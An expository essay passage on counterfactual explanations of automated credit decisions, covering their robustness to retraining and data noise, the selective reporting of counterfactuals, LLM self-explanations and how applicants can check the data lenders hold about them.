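Six months after the refusal, the lender retrains its model. The weights barely change, but the threshold rises to 0.85. An income of £50,000 still scores 0.8, so the applicant now needs £51,250. If she reapplies with an income of £50,000 and nothing else changed, the lender refuses her again, and she may reasonably suspect that the original letter was false.

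The lender can find out by running her altered application on both the archived system and the current one. The table shows both results for three incomes that a letter might have contained.

| Income in the letter | System on the day of the decision | System after retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | Refusal | Refusal | The letter was false when the lender sent it |
| £50,000 | Approval | Refusal | The letter was true, but is out of date as advice |
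| £51,250 | Approval | Approval | The letter was true and still works as advice |

The two failures call for different responses. If the letter was false when sent, the lender misdescribed its decision and owes the applicant a correction, and anything she based on the letter, such as a complaint, should be reviewed. If the letter is merely out of date, it still describes the refusal accurately and she can use it to contest that decision, but she needs a new figure or a lender willing to honour the old one. Without an archive, nobody can tell which failure occurred.

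### How often retraining defeats a counterfactual

A counterfactual is robust if it stays valid under small changes to the model or the input. The closest counterfactual is usually not robust, because it lies at the boundary between the two outcomes, where a small shift can put it on the wrong side.

Kostrzewa and Zięba tested this with eight kinds of change to a model, including retraining from a different random start, resampling the training data, mislabelling a few records and altering the network's size. They trained five networks on each of four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each. On average, the altered models disagreed with the originals on only about 3% of predictions. But 32% to 48% of the valid counterfactuals from the 2017 method failed, depending on the dataset. The failure rate was highest for HELOC, the only dataset about lending.

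The table compares the 2017 method with some alternatives. "Survival" is the average share of valid counterfactuals that the altered models accepted. The distances are averages across features, scaled by the median absolute deviation.

| Method | Survival, HELOC | Distance, HELOC | Survival, breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 52.1% | 0.435 | 67.8% |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.363 | 58.5% |
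| Nearest real record | 83.1% | 0.858 | 94.8% |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.920 | 97.0% |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 0.948 | 98.5% |
| RobX (balanced setting) | 100.0% | 0.959 | 99.9% |

RobX accepts a candidate only if the model also scores random points around it well, and otherwise moves it towards a real record that passes this test. BetaRCE trains 32 models on resampled data and looks for an input that would very probably get the desired decision from at least 90% of such models. RNCE proves that a counterfactual survives every sufficiently small change to the network's weights. On HELOC, all three more than double the distance between the applicant's record and the counterfactual, so an applicant would have to change considerably more to follow the advice.

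APΔS looks like an exception, since on HELOC it beats the 2017 method on both counts. It samples small random changes to the weights and requires nearly all the resulting networks to accept the counterfactual. Trial updates determine the size of these changes, and they moved the weights about six times as far for HELOC as for breast cancer. That probably explains why the method left enough margin on HELOC but not on the breast-cancer data. There, 94% of its counterfactuals survived small changes to the weights, but only 11% survived retraining from a new random start, and retraining is the change that lenders actually make. Kostrzewa and Zięba point out that this doesn't contradict the method's guarantee, which covers only small changes to the weights.

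These figures come from small networks and numeric data, and the researchers let every feature vary, including those a person could not change. They are good evidence that closest counterfactuals are fragile, but weaker evidence of how fragile they are at any particular bank.

### Models that are equally accurate

A lender could often have trained many models that predict repayment about equally well but give different predictions for particular people. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, studied whether one change to an application would lead to approval under all of them. He trained 24 linear models on the German credit data and limited each rejected person's changes to a distance of 2, with every feature scaled by its standard deviation. Within that limit, 92.5% of people could obtain approval under a typical model. Only 64.4% could obtain it under every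 model when the change could differ from model to model, and 57.2% could do so with a single change. When Jabbari raised the limit to 5, his method found a single change that worked for all 24 models in 99.7% of cases.

Other models may not accept an input that a known set of models accepts. In another test, Jabbari looked for the closest input that 12 neural networks would all accept, then tried it on 50 new networks trained in a similar way. All 50 accepted it in only 0% to 2% of cases, depending on the dataset. Searching for the largest margin within the limit, instead of the shortest distance, raised this rate to 90% on data about reoffending, but only to 14% on the German credit data.

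This is a strict standard, since one refusal out of 50 counts as a failure, and the rates are not comparable with those for retraining. They matter to someone who will face the lender's next model or another lender's. They are no reason to doubt a letter about a past decision, because only one model made that decision.

### Errors in the input

Noise in the data is a separate problem because it can change the decision even when the model stays the same. The £50,000 figure in the letter leaves no margin for such errors. If the applicant's income is recorded as £49,500 when she reapplies, perhaps because the payroll feed leaves out a small allowance, she scores 0.78 and the lender refuses.

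Suppose the income recorded for her next application differs from her true income by a random error with a standard deviation of £1,000, as likely to be too high as too low. If she aims for exactly £50,000, the lender will refuse her half the time. To reduce that to 5%, she would have to aim for £51,645. This income would also have been enough after the threshold rose to 0.85, so here the same margin protects against both the recording error and the change in threshold.

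Adding a margin to the income figure in an explanation makes it better advice but can stop an applicant from noticing an error in the lender's data. "If your income had been £51,645, we would have offered you the loan" is true of a refused application for which £50,000 would have been just enough. But if the applicant really earned £50,500 and the lender had recorded £30,000, she would see that her income was below £51,645 and conclude that the refusal was correct. If the letter had said £50,000, she would have realised that something was wrong. A lender that wants to support both uses has to give two figures, the income that would have been just enough on the day and the income it recommends aiming for.

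### Who should provide the margin

Methods for robust recourse create the margin by requiring the applicant to change more. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proposes a way to generate robust counterfactuals in which the user sets a minimum average score from a group of models. A higher minimum moves the counterfactual further from the decision boundary.

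Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, object that this burden falls unevenly. They prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, an input becomes more robust only by moving to a region where favourable outcomes are more dominant in the training data. Such regions tend to reflect how the majority lives. Across 36 datasets and several methods, advice that survived model updates more often was usually also more unequal in the burden it placed on different demographic groups. This finding is correlational but consistent with the proof.

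As an alternative, they propose that when the lender updates its model, it train several equally good candidates and deploy the one that keeps the most earlier advice valid. If each candidate independently has a probability *p* of accepting a person who followed her letter, the probability that at least one of *k* candidates accepts her is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* at 52%, the survival rate of the 2017 method on HELOC, that probability would be 97% for five candidates.

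That calculation applies to one person and assumes that the candidate models are drawn independently from all the equally good ones. But the lender deploys a single model for everyone, and a model that keeps one applicant's recommendation valid may not keep another's valid. Ganesh and colleagues tested this case by choosing the model that kept the largest share of recommendations valid. Choosing among 10 models increased that share, and choosing among 100 increased it further. The gains were largest where about half of the recommendations would have stayed valid anyway, and small where nearly all or nearly none would have. The method helps only applicants who return to the same lender, whereas building a margin into the advice may also help with other lenders.

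Developers usually train several models before choosing one, so this seems reasonable to ask of a lender. It would not replace a commitment to individual applicants, because even the best candidate model often left some of the advice invalid.

### Models trained to mislead

All these failures could be unintentional. But Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) that someone can also train a neural network so that common search methods, including the 2017 method and DiCE, return misleading counterfactuals. Checking that a counterfactual is valid does not protect against this, because a valid counterfactual can still mislead if the search missed much easier ones. Slack and colleagues suggest searches that guarantee the best counterfactual. For the same reason, an outside auditor should run an independent search, not just confirm the lender's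 counterfactuals.

### Language models that explain themselves

When a large language model makes the decision, the user can ask it for a counterfactual. For example, if a model predicts a high risk of heart disease for a man with a blood pressure of 135, a clinician might ask what would have changed the prediction to low risk. The model may reply that it would have predicted low risk at 110. This reply is more text from the same model, and nothing in how the model generates it ensures that it is true, even though it reads like a report of a search.

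In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models had three prediction tasks: whether a person's income was above $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had two to four features and between 1,600 and 1,936 possible combinations of feature values. The researchers first collected a model's prediction for every combination. They then asked the model to revise each input so that its answer would have been different, and looked up its earlier prediction for the revised input. Because they had every prediction, they also knew the smallest revision that would have worked.

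The request had two forms. One asked only for a revision that would change the answer, and the other asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to measure its size. The table gives averages over the seven models. "Excess" is how much further the valid revisions were from the original than they needed to be, as a share of the largest possible distance.

| Task | Any revision: valid | Any revision: excess | Smallest revision: valid | Smallest revision: excess |
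|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.1% | 12.7% | 36.3% | 1.9% |
| House prices | 95.6% | 36.3% | 19.6% | 2.6% |
| Heart disease | 97.9% | 35.7% | 27.1% | 2.1% |

When the models were not asked for a small change, they mostly chose values well past the decision boundary. Asked to revise a house so that it would cost more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. Such an answer is valid but gives almost no information about where the boundary lies. The loan applicant would likewise learn little from being told that she would have been approved with no debt, no missed payments and 40 years in her job.

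When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, the models usually changed too little and the prediction stayed the same. In the loan example, this would be like a letter giving an income of £45,000 when the loan would still be refused at that income. No model gave a valid change in more than 67% of cases on any task, and none found the smallest valid change in more than 32%.

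To find out why counterfactuals were invalid, the researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces. The traces compared distances correctly but contained no attempt to predict the model's own answer to the revised input, and they often treated the decision as another model's. Instructing the model to make such predictions raised validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Inconsistent predictions did not explain the failures. When the researchers put the income task to one model in 50 different wordings, 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid in every wording. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, since o3 picked the closest of four options correctly every time.

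A later test had better results. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten openly available models to edit texts as little as possible so that their own classification would change. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative in one task and judged whether one sentence follows from another in the other. The smallest models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, succeeded in 4% to 51% of cases, and the largest, with 70 to 72 billion, in 87% to 94%. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

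Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" in a film review is a small edit that obviously points towards the other answer. Finding the exact floor area at which a house becomes expensive requires the model to identify a numerical boundary, and model size seems to help less with that. The range of models also differed, as the smallest that Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters. Their result is more relevant to letters about loans.

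Kalyvas and colleagues also found that a more convincing explanation can be less accurate. In one version, they asked the model to list the words behind its classification and then edit only those words. These edits were smaller in most settings and more closely matched the words people had marked as important. But overall they changed the classification less often than edits the model made with the original exchange still in its context.

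*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a more favourable test of self-explanations. It calls an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs, and argues that language models' explanations do help. This is compatible with the poor results for the smallest changes, because an explanation can improve an observer's guesses on average even if the particular figure in it is wrong. Such an explanation may be useful to someone who wants a general idea of how a model behaves, but the loan applicant needs the correct figure.

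The models in these two experiments date from spring 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones, so the percentages may be out of date. The same check can be used on any model, by feeding it the altered input and seeing whether its answer changes. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), which studies whether training can improve such explanations, also uses this check. Mayne and colleagues stress that it must be done in a new conversation, where the earlier answer cannot influence the new one. If the model's answers vary from run to run, a lender would need to repeat the query many times and report how often the outcome changed.

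## Choosing which true counterfactuals to report

More than one statement can pass every test, leaving the lender to choose which to send. Suppose the lender considers incomes from £30,000 to £60,000 and debts from £0 to £10,000, both in steps of £1,000, along with one to nine years in the job and either one missed payment or none. These values give 6,137 ways to change the application. The lender would have approved 5,586 of the changed applications, each of which gives a true counterfactual. Only thirteen of these change a single input: eleven raise the applicant's income to between £50,000 and £60,000, one removes the missed payment, and one gives her nine years in the job.

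Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that several varied counterfactuals are often more informative than the closest one, and that the right set depends on the case. A search that rewards variety, such as DiCE, can supply candidates, but it can't determine which of them explain the refusal or whether the lender may leave some out.

### Reasons, "because" and "even if"

In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) first look for the facts that keep a decision as it is. They consider systems whose inputs are all yes-or-no. In their example, a university admits anyone who passed its entrance exam and meets at least one of three conditions: having applied before, having high grades or having work experience. The university admits Greg, who passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but has low grades.

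Their main terms are these:

- A sufficient reason is a set of the person's actual characteristics that guarantees the decision whatever the other characteristics are, and from which nothing can be dropped. Greg has two: the exam with his earlier application, and the exam with his work experience.
- The complete reason joins all the sufficient reasons with "or". Greg passed the exam and had either applied before or worked.
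- A necessary characteristic appears in every sufficient reason. For Greg, only the exam does.
- A necessary reason exists only when the necessary characteristics are also sufficient by themselves. Greg has none, because the exam alone would not have got him in.

Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only when a decision has exactly one sufficient reason, meaning that a single set of characteristics is the complete reason. Susan passed the exam and has high grades, but she has never applied before and has no work experience. Under their rule, we can say that the university admitted her because she passed the exam and has high grades, but we can't give a "because" explanation of this kind for Greg.

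For "even if" statements, they first make the change and then look for the complete reason in the altered case. Suppose a second university also lets applicants who passed the exam qualify by coming from a rich hometown, as Susan does. It would admit her even if her grades were low, because she passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown.

Applying these definitions to the loan requires one alternative value for each input: an income of £50,000, no missed payment, nine years in the job and no debt. Any one of the first three alternatives would have led to approval, so the refusal was guaranteed only by the combination of her £30,000 income, her missed payment and her single year in the job. Her debt made no difference. The lender can therefore truthfully write, "If your income had been £50,000, we would have offered you the loan." But "We refused you because your income was £30,000" is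 false by Darwiche and Hirth's definition, since it omits the missed payment and the single year in the job. The lender could also write that, because of those three facts, it would have refused her even if she had had no debt.

The result depends on the alternatives, as it did when the program removed evidence. If the alternatives are an income of £40,000, a debt of £8,000, five years in the job and no missed payment, the refusal has two sufficient reasons: the missed payment with the low income, and the missed payment with the short time in the job. The missed payment is now the only necessary characteristic, and the lender cannot say the refusal was "because" of any one set of facts.

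Reporting one sufficient reason can also hide an objectionable one. A third university in the paper admits people with good grades if they passed the exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. If the university tells her only that her grades and exam result were enough, the reason is correct, but she doesn't learn that her grades and hometown would also have been enough.

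### Nine axioms and five kinds of counterfactual

The nine axioms in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* are promises that a program for producing counterfactuals could make:

- Success: there is always at least one explanation.
- Non-triviality: no explanation is empty.
- Equivalence: people with the same decision get the same explanations.
- Feasibility: an explanation consists of values the person actually has.
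- Coreness: it consists of values that everyone with that decision has.
- Sceptical validity: changing all the values it names, to anything else, changes the decision.
- Novelty: it consists of values the person does not have.
- Strong validity: nobody who has those values gets the original decision.
- Weak validity: putting those values into this person's data changes the decision.

The paper proves that seven combinations of these axioms, all including success, are impossible to satisfy. For example, a lender that explains every refusal cannot guarantee that every explanation will identify something in the applicant's data that would alter the decision if changed to any other value. Nor can it guarantee that every explanation will give new values that would prevent a refusal for everyone who had them.

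The compatible combinations produce five kinds of counterfactual. In the paper's example, a program chooses an outing for a friend. It picks the beach if it is hot, the mountain if it is mild and the friend likes climbing or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise. The table is for a mild day and a friend who likes climbing, so the program picks the mountain.

| Kind | Axioms that define it | What would have prevented the mountain |
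|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Coreness, non-triviality | None exists (for the beach, it is "not hot") |
| Local necessary reason | Feasibility, sceptical validity | "Not mild", or "not a climber" |
| Global sufficient reason | Strong validity | "Hot", "a reader", or "freezing and a climber" |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | Novelty, strong validity | "Hot", or "a reader" |
| Credulous sufficient reason | Novelty, weak validity | "Freezing", as well as "hot" and "a reader" |

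"Freezing" is only a credulous reason because it works for this friend but not for everyone. A friend who likes skiing would still go to the mountain. According to the paper, nearly all existing programs produce credulous reasons, including every method that searches for the closest valid input. The lender's letter also gives a credulous reason, since an income of £50,000 would not be enough for everyone.

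The paper concludes that necessary reasons suit people better where they exist, because one short statement covers many possible changes. It relies on earlier research into people's preference for short explanations and does not test the five kinds on users. Necessary reasons are scarce when inputs are numbers. The applicant's refusal has no local necessary reason, since an income of £31,000 or a second missed payment would have left it unchanged. If the lender recorded only whether she had ever missed a payment, "If you had not missed a payment" would qualify as one.

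Stronger guarantees are also harder to check. One run of the system is enough to check whether a credulous reason works. Checking that certain values rule out a decision for everyone is co-NP-complete for the logical formulas the paper studies, so no known method is fast in every case.

According to the paper, Darwiche and Hirth's necessary characteristics do not amount to a counterfactual explanation, because removing them need not change the decision. In Darwiche and Hirth's own example, a system says yes when *Z* holds and *X* and *Y* are either both true or both false. If all three are true, all three are necessary, and changing any one of them changes the decision, but changing *X* and *Y* together does not. Why a decision was made and what would have happened if the facts were different are therefore separate questions, and a lender can answer one without answering the other.

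### The demand for an equation

White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) argue in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* that altered inputs, however well chosen, do not satisfactorily explain a decision by themselves. Their example is Mr Jones, who earns $32,000 and would have got a loan if he had earned $35,000. His salary may have had no effect on the decision until it reached $35,000, or $34,000 may have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. The single counterfactual is compatible with both possibilities. It does not show how much each input matters, how the score changes as an input rises, or how inputs interact.

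They take their standard from the philosopher James Woodward. An explanation in his sense consists of the actual values and a generalisation that correctly describes how the outcome would change if someone intervened on them. The generalisation has to be causal. "Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy" and the fact that John Jones takes them together imply that he will avoid pregnancy, but the pills do not explain why.

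The CLEAR method fits an equation to the system's behaviour near the person's data, finds counterfactuals by querying the system, and reports how far the equation's predictions differ from the system's outputs. In one example, a neural network gave a person a probability of 0.26 of earning over $50,000. Changing the record to "married" raised the probability to 0.57, while the equation predicted 0.61.

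For the invented lender, the equation would be its formula. The applicant could use it to work out how much each input counted, which no single counterfactual shows. But it helps her only if the lender also gives her the rule about high incomes in new jobs, and if the figures in her letter come from the system rather than from an approximation such as CLEAR's. White and d'Avila Garcez accept that a faithful equation may be too complicated for many readers. They would show it to a data scientist and tell a bank customer only which inputs had the most effect.

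### Whether a counterfactual is already causal

One can reply that a counterfactual about inputs can be causal without an equation, because the lender can set an input and observe the decision, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues pointed out.

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, tests this reply against Pearl and Woodward's account of causation. On that account, one variable directly causes another, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on the first changes the second while the rest stay fixed. A valid counterfactual that changes one input meets this condition. If it changes several, Baron treats them together as a single variable, so the group is a cause and each input is part of that cause. He concludes that counterfactuals of the 2017 kind always carry some causal information.

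His treatment of groups admits slightly too many causes. Suppose the lender also stores the colour of the applicant's car but never uses it. Changing her income to £50,000 and her car from red to blue changes the decision, so the colour would count as part of a cause. Fernández-Loría and colleagues exclude the colour by requiring that no smaller part of the change would be enough to change the decision.

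The reply does not show that the information is complete, and Baron argues that it often isn't. A search for the closest counterfactual can report one input and omit another that would also have changed the decision, but at a more distant value. He imagines a lender that builds a distance function that places any change of race further away than any change of income, savings or debt. Even if race was a cause of the refusal, the search will never return it. Filters that remove changes a person cannot make also keep race and age out of the results, even when nobody intends to hide them.

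Baron therefore proposes giving people two lists. The first contains every cause, whether it acts alone or only in a group, with a guarantee that there are no others. The second contains changes the person could realistically make. The invented applicant's first list would contain income, the missed payment and years in the job as causes in their own right. Debt would appear as part of a cause, since an income of £45,000 with a debt of £6,000 would also have been enough. Baron suggests a searchable database for longer lists, but leaves open whether anyone can compute them. Twenty inputs form more than a million groups, and each group can take many values.

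So the reply defeats the charge that counterfactuals about inputs are mere correlations. White and d'Avila Garcez allow that one can regard these counterfactuals as causal explanations, though "at best, shallow" ones. How much more a person needs depends on what she wants to conclude. One counterfactual is enough to show that income mattered, but she needs the complete list to conclude that race did not. To compare the weight of income with that of a missed payment, she needs something like the equation, because even the complete list contains no amounts.

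### A true letter about income alone

Suppose the lender buys its payment records from a careless supplier and finds disputes about them expensive. It writes to the applicant, "If your income had been £50,000, we would have offered you the loan", and doesn't mention the missed payment. This statement is true, and the search returns the same counterfactual when the income MAD is 12. The applicant will probably conclude that her income was the problem, and she will have no reason to question the record of a missed payment.

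An honest lender could send the same letter. If it reports only what applicants can still change, its search will skip the missed payment, which is in the past.

*Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares this kind of selection with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until a result looks statistically significant. A complex model can have thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, so a company can search for one that suits it, and can give different ones to the applicant and the regulator. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a 65-year-old man a loan, and his age weighs most in the decision. He would have got the loan if he had been five to ten years younger, or if he had had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. The statement about debt and income is true and gives him something to do, but it hides the bank's reliance on his age and makes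 the refusal look like his responsibility.

They make the same point with a fire in a block of flats that spread because the developer had used flammable materials against the regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls and had installed several fountain walls instead.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that an institution should always provide an explanation aimed at understanding, which gives the core reasons for the decision. It may add advice, but should call it a recommendation. One objection is that every true counterfactual is equally a reason. They answer that some reasons have more influence than others. That is plausible for the man of 65, since they stipulate that age weighed most. In the invented loan, the missed payment took more points off the applicant's score than anything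 else, but the closest change that would have reversed the decision was in her income. Either could be called the core reason. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh admit that they have no method for finding the core reason, and that counterfactuals may be the wrong tool.

Their other proposal does not depend on settling that question. They want developers to "pre-register" the assumptions and methods they use to select counterfactuals, and then keep to them even when the result is unwelcome. The lender would publish its distance function, its stand-in values and its filters before seeing any applications. It could still register a bad distance function, like the one that always puts race last. But an auditor could find it, and the lender could not switch functions from one applicant to the next.

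Barocas and colleagues trace the lender's freedom to easily overlooked assumptions. They discuss counterfactuals together with the "principal reasons" that US law has long required, since both mention only a few features. One assumption is that the spread of values in the training data is enough to put different features on a common scale. With the MAD, £12,000 of income equals half a missed payment, but the MAD doesn't measure how hard either is for this applicant to change. The other assumptions they list are that a feature matters only to the decision at hand, that the model is stable, that its output always moves in one direction as a feature rises, and that it has only two outcomes. The refusal at £65,000 violates the assumption about direction. Whenever an assumption fails, someone at the lender has to decide what to do, and Barocas and colleagues warn that this gives decision makers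 unchecked power.

They also identify a legitimate reason for saying less: useful explanations make it hard to keep a model secret. If the applicant learns that either an income of £50,000 or nine years in the job would have been just enough, and guesses that the formula is linear, she can infer that each year counts as much as £2,500 of income. A few more letters would reveal most of the formula. Secrecy may justify withholding exact weights, but it doesn't justify leaving out the missed payment, which the lender can mention without giving its weight.

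### Reporting rules for each use

Whatever the use, the lender should fix its method of selection before it sees the case, and tell the applicant whether its list is complete. What belongs on the list depends on what she will do with it:

- **Understanding the refusal.** The lender should report every single change that would have been enough, and not only the closest. It should write "because" only before the complete reason.
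- **Contesting it.** The list has to include causes that nobody can change, such as age or race, so the lender must switch off any filter for realistic changes. If it could not check every combination of inputs, it should name the ones it checked.
- **Getting a different decision next time.** Here the filter belongs. The lender should report only steps open to this applicant, label them as recommendations, and send them in addition to the reasons for the refusal.
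- **Checking the data.** The lender should give the recorded value of each input that could have changed the decision.
- **Finding faults in the system.** Developers need the formula and the rules as well as the counterfactuals. They should also keep changes that no person could make: if the model can respond to an applicant's becoming ten years younger, a counterfactual with that change describes the model correctly.

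When a model has hundreds of inputs, the full list will not fit in a letter. The lender can then print a few entries chosen by its published method, state how many it left out, and let the applicant look up the rest.

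## Checking the data held about a person

The letter about an income of £50,000 is based on the figures in the lender's file, and it would pass the tests described so far even if those figures were wrong. The applicant is better placed to spot a mistake, because she knows her own income, debts and payments or can look them up.

Wachter and colleagues propose a "guided audit", in which a person uses the counterfactual to decide which of their records to check first. They argue that people need this help because European law lets them correct inaccurate data about themselves but doesn't require organisations to reveal which data a decision depended on.

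Wachter and colleagues also use the audit to defend a method that ignores how features affect one another. This is a weakness when the applicant wants advice, but they consider it sensible in an audit to treat errors in different features as independent. A causal model would be hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and it may be irrelevant.

### Independent corrections and independent errors

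This defence treats two ideas as one. The first is that correcting a field doesn't change the other fields. That is true of most fields, but not of those that software calculates from the corrected one. When a bank corrects an applicant's income, it also has to recalculate her debt-to-income ratio. Huang and Grote mention that a bank might use the wrong formula for this ratio, in which case the income and debt are right and only the ratio is wrong.

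The other idea, that an error in one field makes an error in another no more likely, is often false. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), a US advocacy group, lists some typical errors in credit reports: debts left by identity thieves, living people marked as dead, and "mixed files", which contain information about somebody else. A mixed file can add both a stranger's loans and their missed payments. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, similarly mention public records that belong to a person with the same name. A data feed that sends last year's figures will make many fields wrong at once.

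Suppose a lender has the wrong income in 1% of its files and the wrong debt in 1%. If the errors are independent, both fields are wrong in one file in 10,000. If half the errors in each field come from mixed files in which both are wrong, both are wrong in about one file in 200. In that case, when an applicant discovers that her income is wrong, the chance that her debt is also wrong is about one half, rather than one in a hundred. She should check every field that came from the same source, including those her letter did not mention.

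The 2017 distance function has another problem as a guide to errors. It scales each field by the median absolute deviation, which measures how much people differ from one another, not how inaccurately a lender records their data. The function puts an income of £50,000 closer than a clean payment record, so using it to find errors assumes that a mistake about income is more likely. But if the lender copies incomes from payslips and buys payment records from a careless supplier, a mistake in the payment record is more likely. A lender that wants its letters to expose errors should scale each field by how often, and by how much, past records have been wrong.

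### A missed payment that belongs to someone else

Suppose the lender has correctly recorded the applicant's income, debt and time in the job, but the missed payment on her file belongs to another woman with the same name. Without it, the applicant scores 0.8 and the lender approves her.

After reading the letter about income, she checks her payslips, which show £30,000. She has no reason to think anything is wrong, so she accepts the refusal. The letter is true, but it leads her to check a field that contains no error.

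Huang and Grote argue that errors in a person's file tend to be random, so nothing ensures that the counterfactual she receives will expose them. They call counterfactuals an inefficient way to find such errors. A bank would do better to confirm the whole record with the applicant, correct it and run the application again.

A defender of the guided audit could reply that the problem is sending only one counterfactual. That reply is fair in this case, because a list of every change that would have been enough on its own would include the missed payment, and the applicant would have recognised at once that it wasn't hers.

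### Two errors that matter only together

Now suppose the missed payment is real, but the lender has taken her income and debt from the other woman's file. The applicant actually earns £40,000 and owes £2,000.

| Correction | Score | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | Refusal |
| Income from £30,000 to £40,000 | 0.4 | Refusal |
| Debt from £10,000 to £2,000 | 0.4 | Refusal |
| Both | 0.8 | Approval |

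The applicant reads that an income of £50,000 would have been enough. She earns £40,000, so she concludes that no mistake about her income could have made the difference. The complete list of single changes doesn't help her this time. Debt isn't on it, because even with no debt she would have scored only 0.5. A clerk who tests the corrections one at a time will also conclude that neither error mattered.

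Her comparison fails because the £50,000 figure is based on the recorded debt of £10,000, which is wrong. With her true debt of £2,000, she would have needed an income of £40,000, which is what she earned. The letter is still true, because it correctly describes how the lender would have treated the same file with a different income.

Huang and Grote describe the same pattern in discrimination. A model might still reject an applicant if she were white, or if she were a man, but offer an interview to a white man with the same record. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires checking combinations of features as well, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

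### What a complete check requires

Let *r* stand for the recorded values, *t* for the true values on the day of the decision, and *D* for the decision system. Errors in the record changed the outcome exactly when

*D*(*t*) ≠ *D*(*r*)

The lender knows *r* and can run *D*, but it doesn't know *t*. The applicant knows *t*, or can find it out, but she has neither *r* nor *D*. A data check is complete if it reveals every case in which the two decisions differ. For an explanation to let her do this by herself, it has to meet three conditions:

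- It discloses the recorded values. If it gives only the £50,000, she can detect an error in her income only when her true income would already have been enough. Someone who earns £45,000 would never learn that the lender had recorded £30,000.
- It is true of the whole decision system, for every value it covers. A wrong figure can lead her to report an error that doesn't exist or overlook one that does.
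- It covers every field, and every group of fields, whose correction would change the decision. Since the lender doesn't know the true values, it has to include any field that could make a difference at some value, alone or with others. All four of the invented lender's inputs qualify, including debt.

The last condition is the hardest to meet because there are so many groups, but it is no longer difficult once the applicant gives the lender her true values. The lender then needs to run the system only once, on *t*, with no search or distance function. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to have "what-if" access to a model, meaning they can try a limited number of alternative inputs. A data check uses only one of those tries.

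For a file with four or even forty fields, a counterfactual adds little to a plain list of what the lender recorded. It becomes useful when the file is too long to read. The lender could then search by source instead of by field, changing all the data from each source or combination of sources together, within plausible limits, to see whether the decision can change. Five sources form only 31 such groups, and this search would catch the pair of errors from the mixed file. The lender would then ask the applicant to check every field from the sources that could have changed the decision, and tell her which sources it had left out.

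### Running the check

For the invented lender, the whole check takes four steps:

1. The lender lists every value that its decision system used, with the source, the date and a definition of each. The list includes values that the software calculated, such as a ratio.
2. The applicant compares the list with payslips, loan statements and other documents from the time of the decision. She reports every mismatch, whether it counted against her or in her favour.
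3. The lender verifies the corrections, enters them all together, recalculates anything that depends on them, and runs the archived decision system again.
4. The lender records the old and new values, the source of each error and both decisions, and sends the applicant a copy.

The documents have to date from the time of the decision, because a later pay rise doesn't make the recorded income wrong. The definitions also have to match, since a figure before tax and a figure after tax can differ and both be right.

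Errors in the applicant's favour can change the result. Suppose the lender recorded her income as £30,000 and her debt as £10,000, but she really earned £50,000 and owed £20,000. Correcting only the income gives a score of 0.8 and an approval, while correcting both gives 0.3 and a refusal. The lender had her income wrong, but it would also have refused her on an accurate record.

The rerun also needs to use the archived system. In the case of the mixed file, the corrected record scores exactly 0.8, so under the later threshold of 0.85 she would still be refused the loan. The errors would then seem to have made no difference, although they caused the original refusal.

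The record in the last step is worth keeping even if the decision stays the same. It stops the old values from returning with the next data delivery, as long as the lender also informs the supplier. Over time, such records would show which fields and sources are often wrong, and which errors often occur together.

### How often errors matter

The most useful figures come from a Federal Trade Commission study of American credit reports. A nationally representative sample of consumers checked their reports from the three national agencies, disputed any errors that might matter, and received new reports and scores. One in five disputed an error and had at least one report changed as a result, though in many cases the score stayed the same. For about 5% of consumers, the score changed enough to affect how risky a lender would consider them and what interest rate it would offer (Claims Journal,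 2013). That is about a quarter of the people who got a correction.

This figure is more than thirteen years old, but the National Consumer Law Center was still relying on the study in June 2026. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, got a higher figure by asking volunteers to check their reports. Just over a third of the 5,858 who did so reported at least one error. But people who already suspect a mistake have more reason to volunteer, and Consumer Reports notes that its sample was not nationally representative. Its figure also includes errors that did not affect a score.

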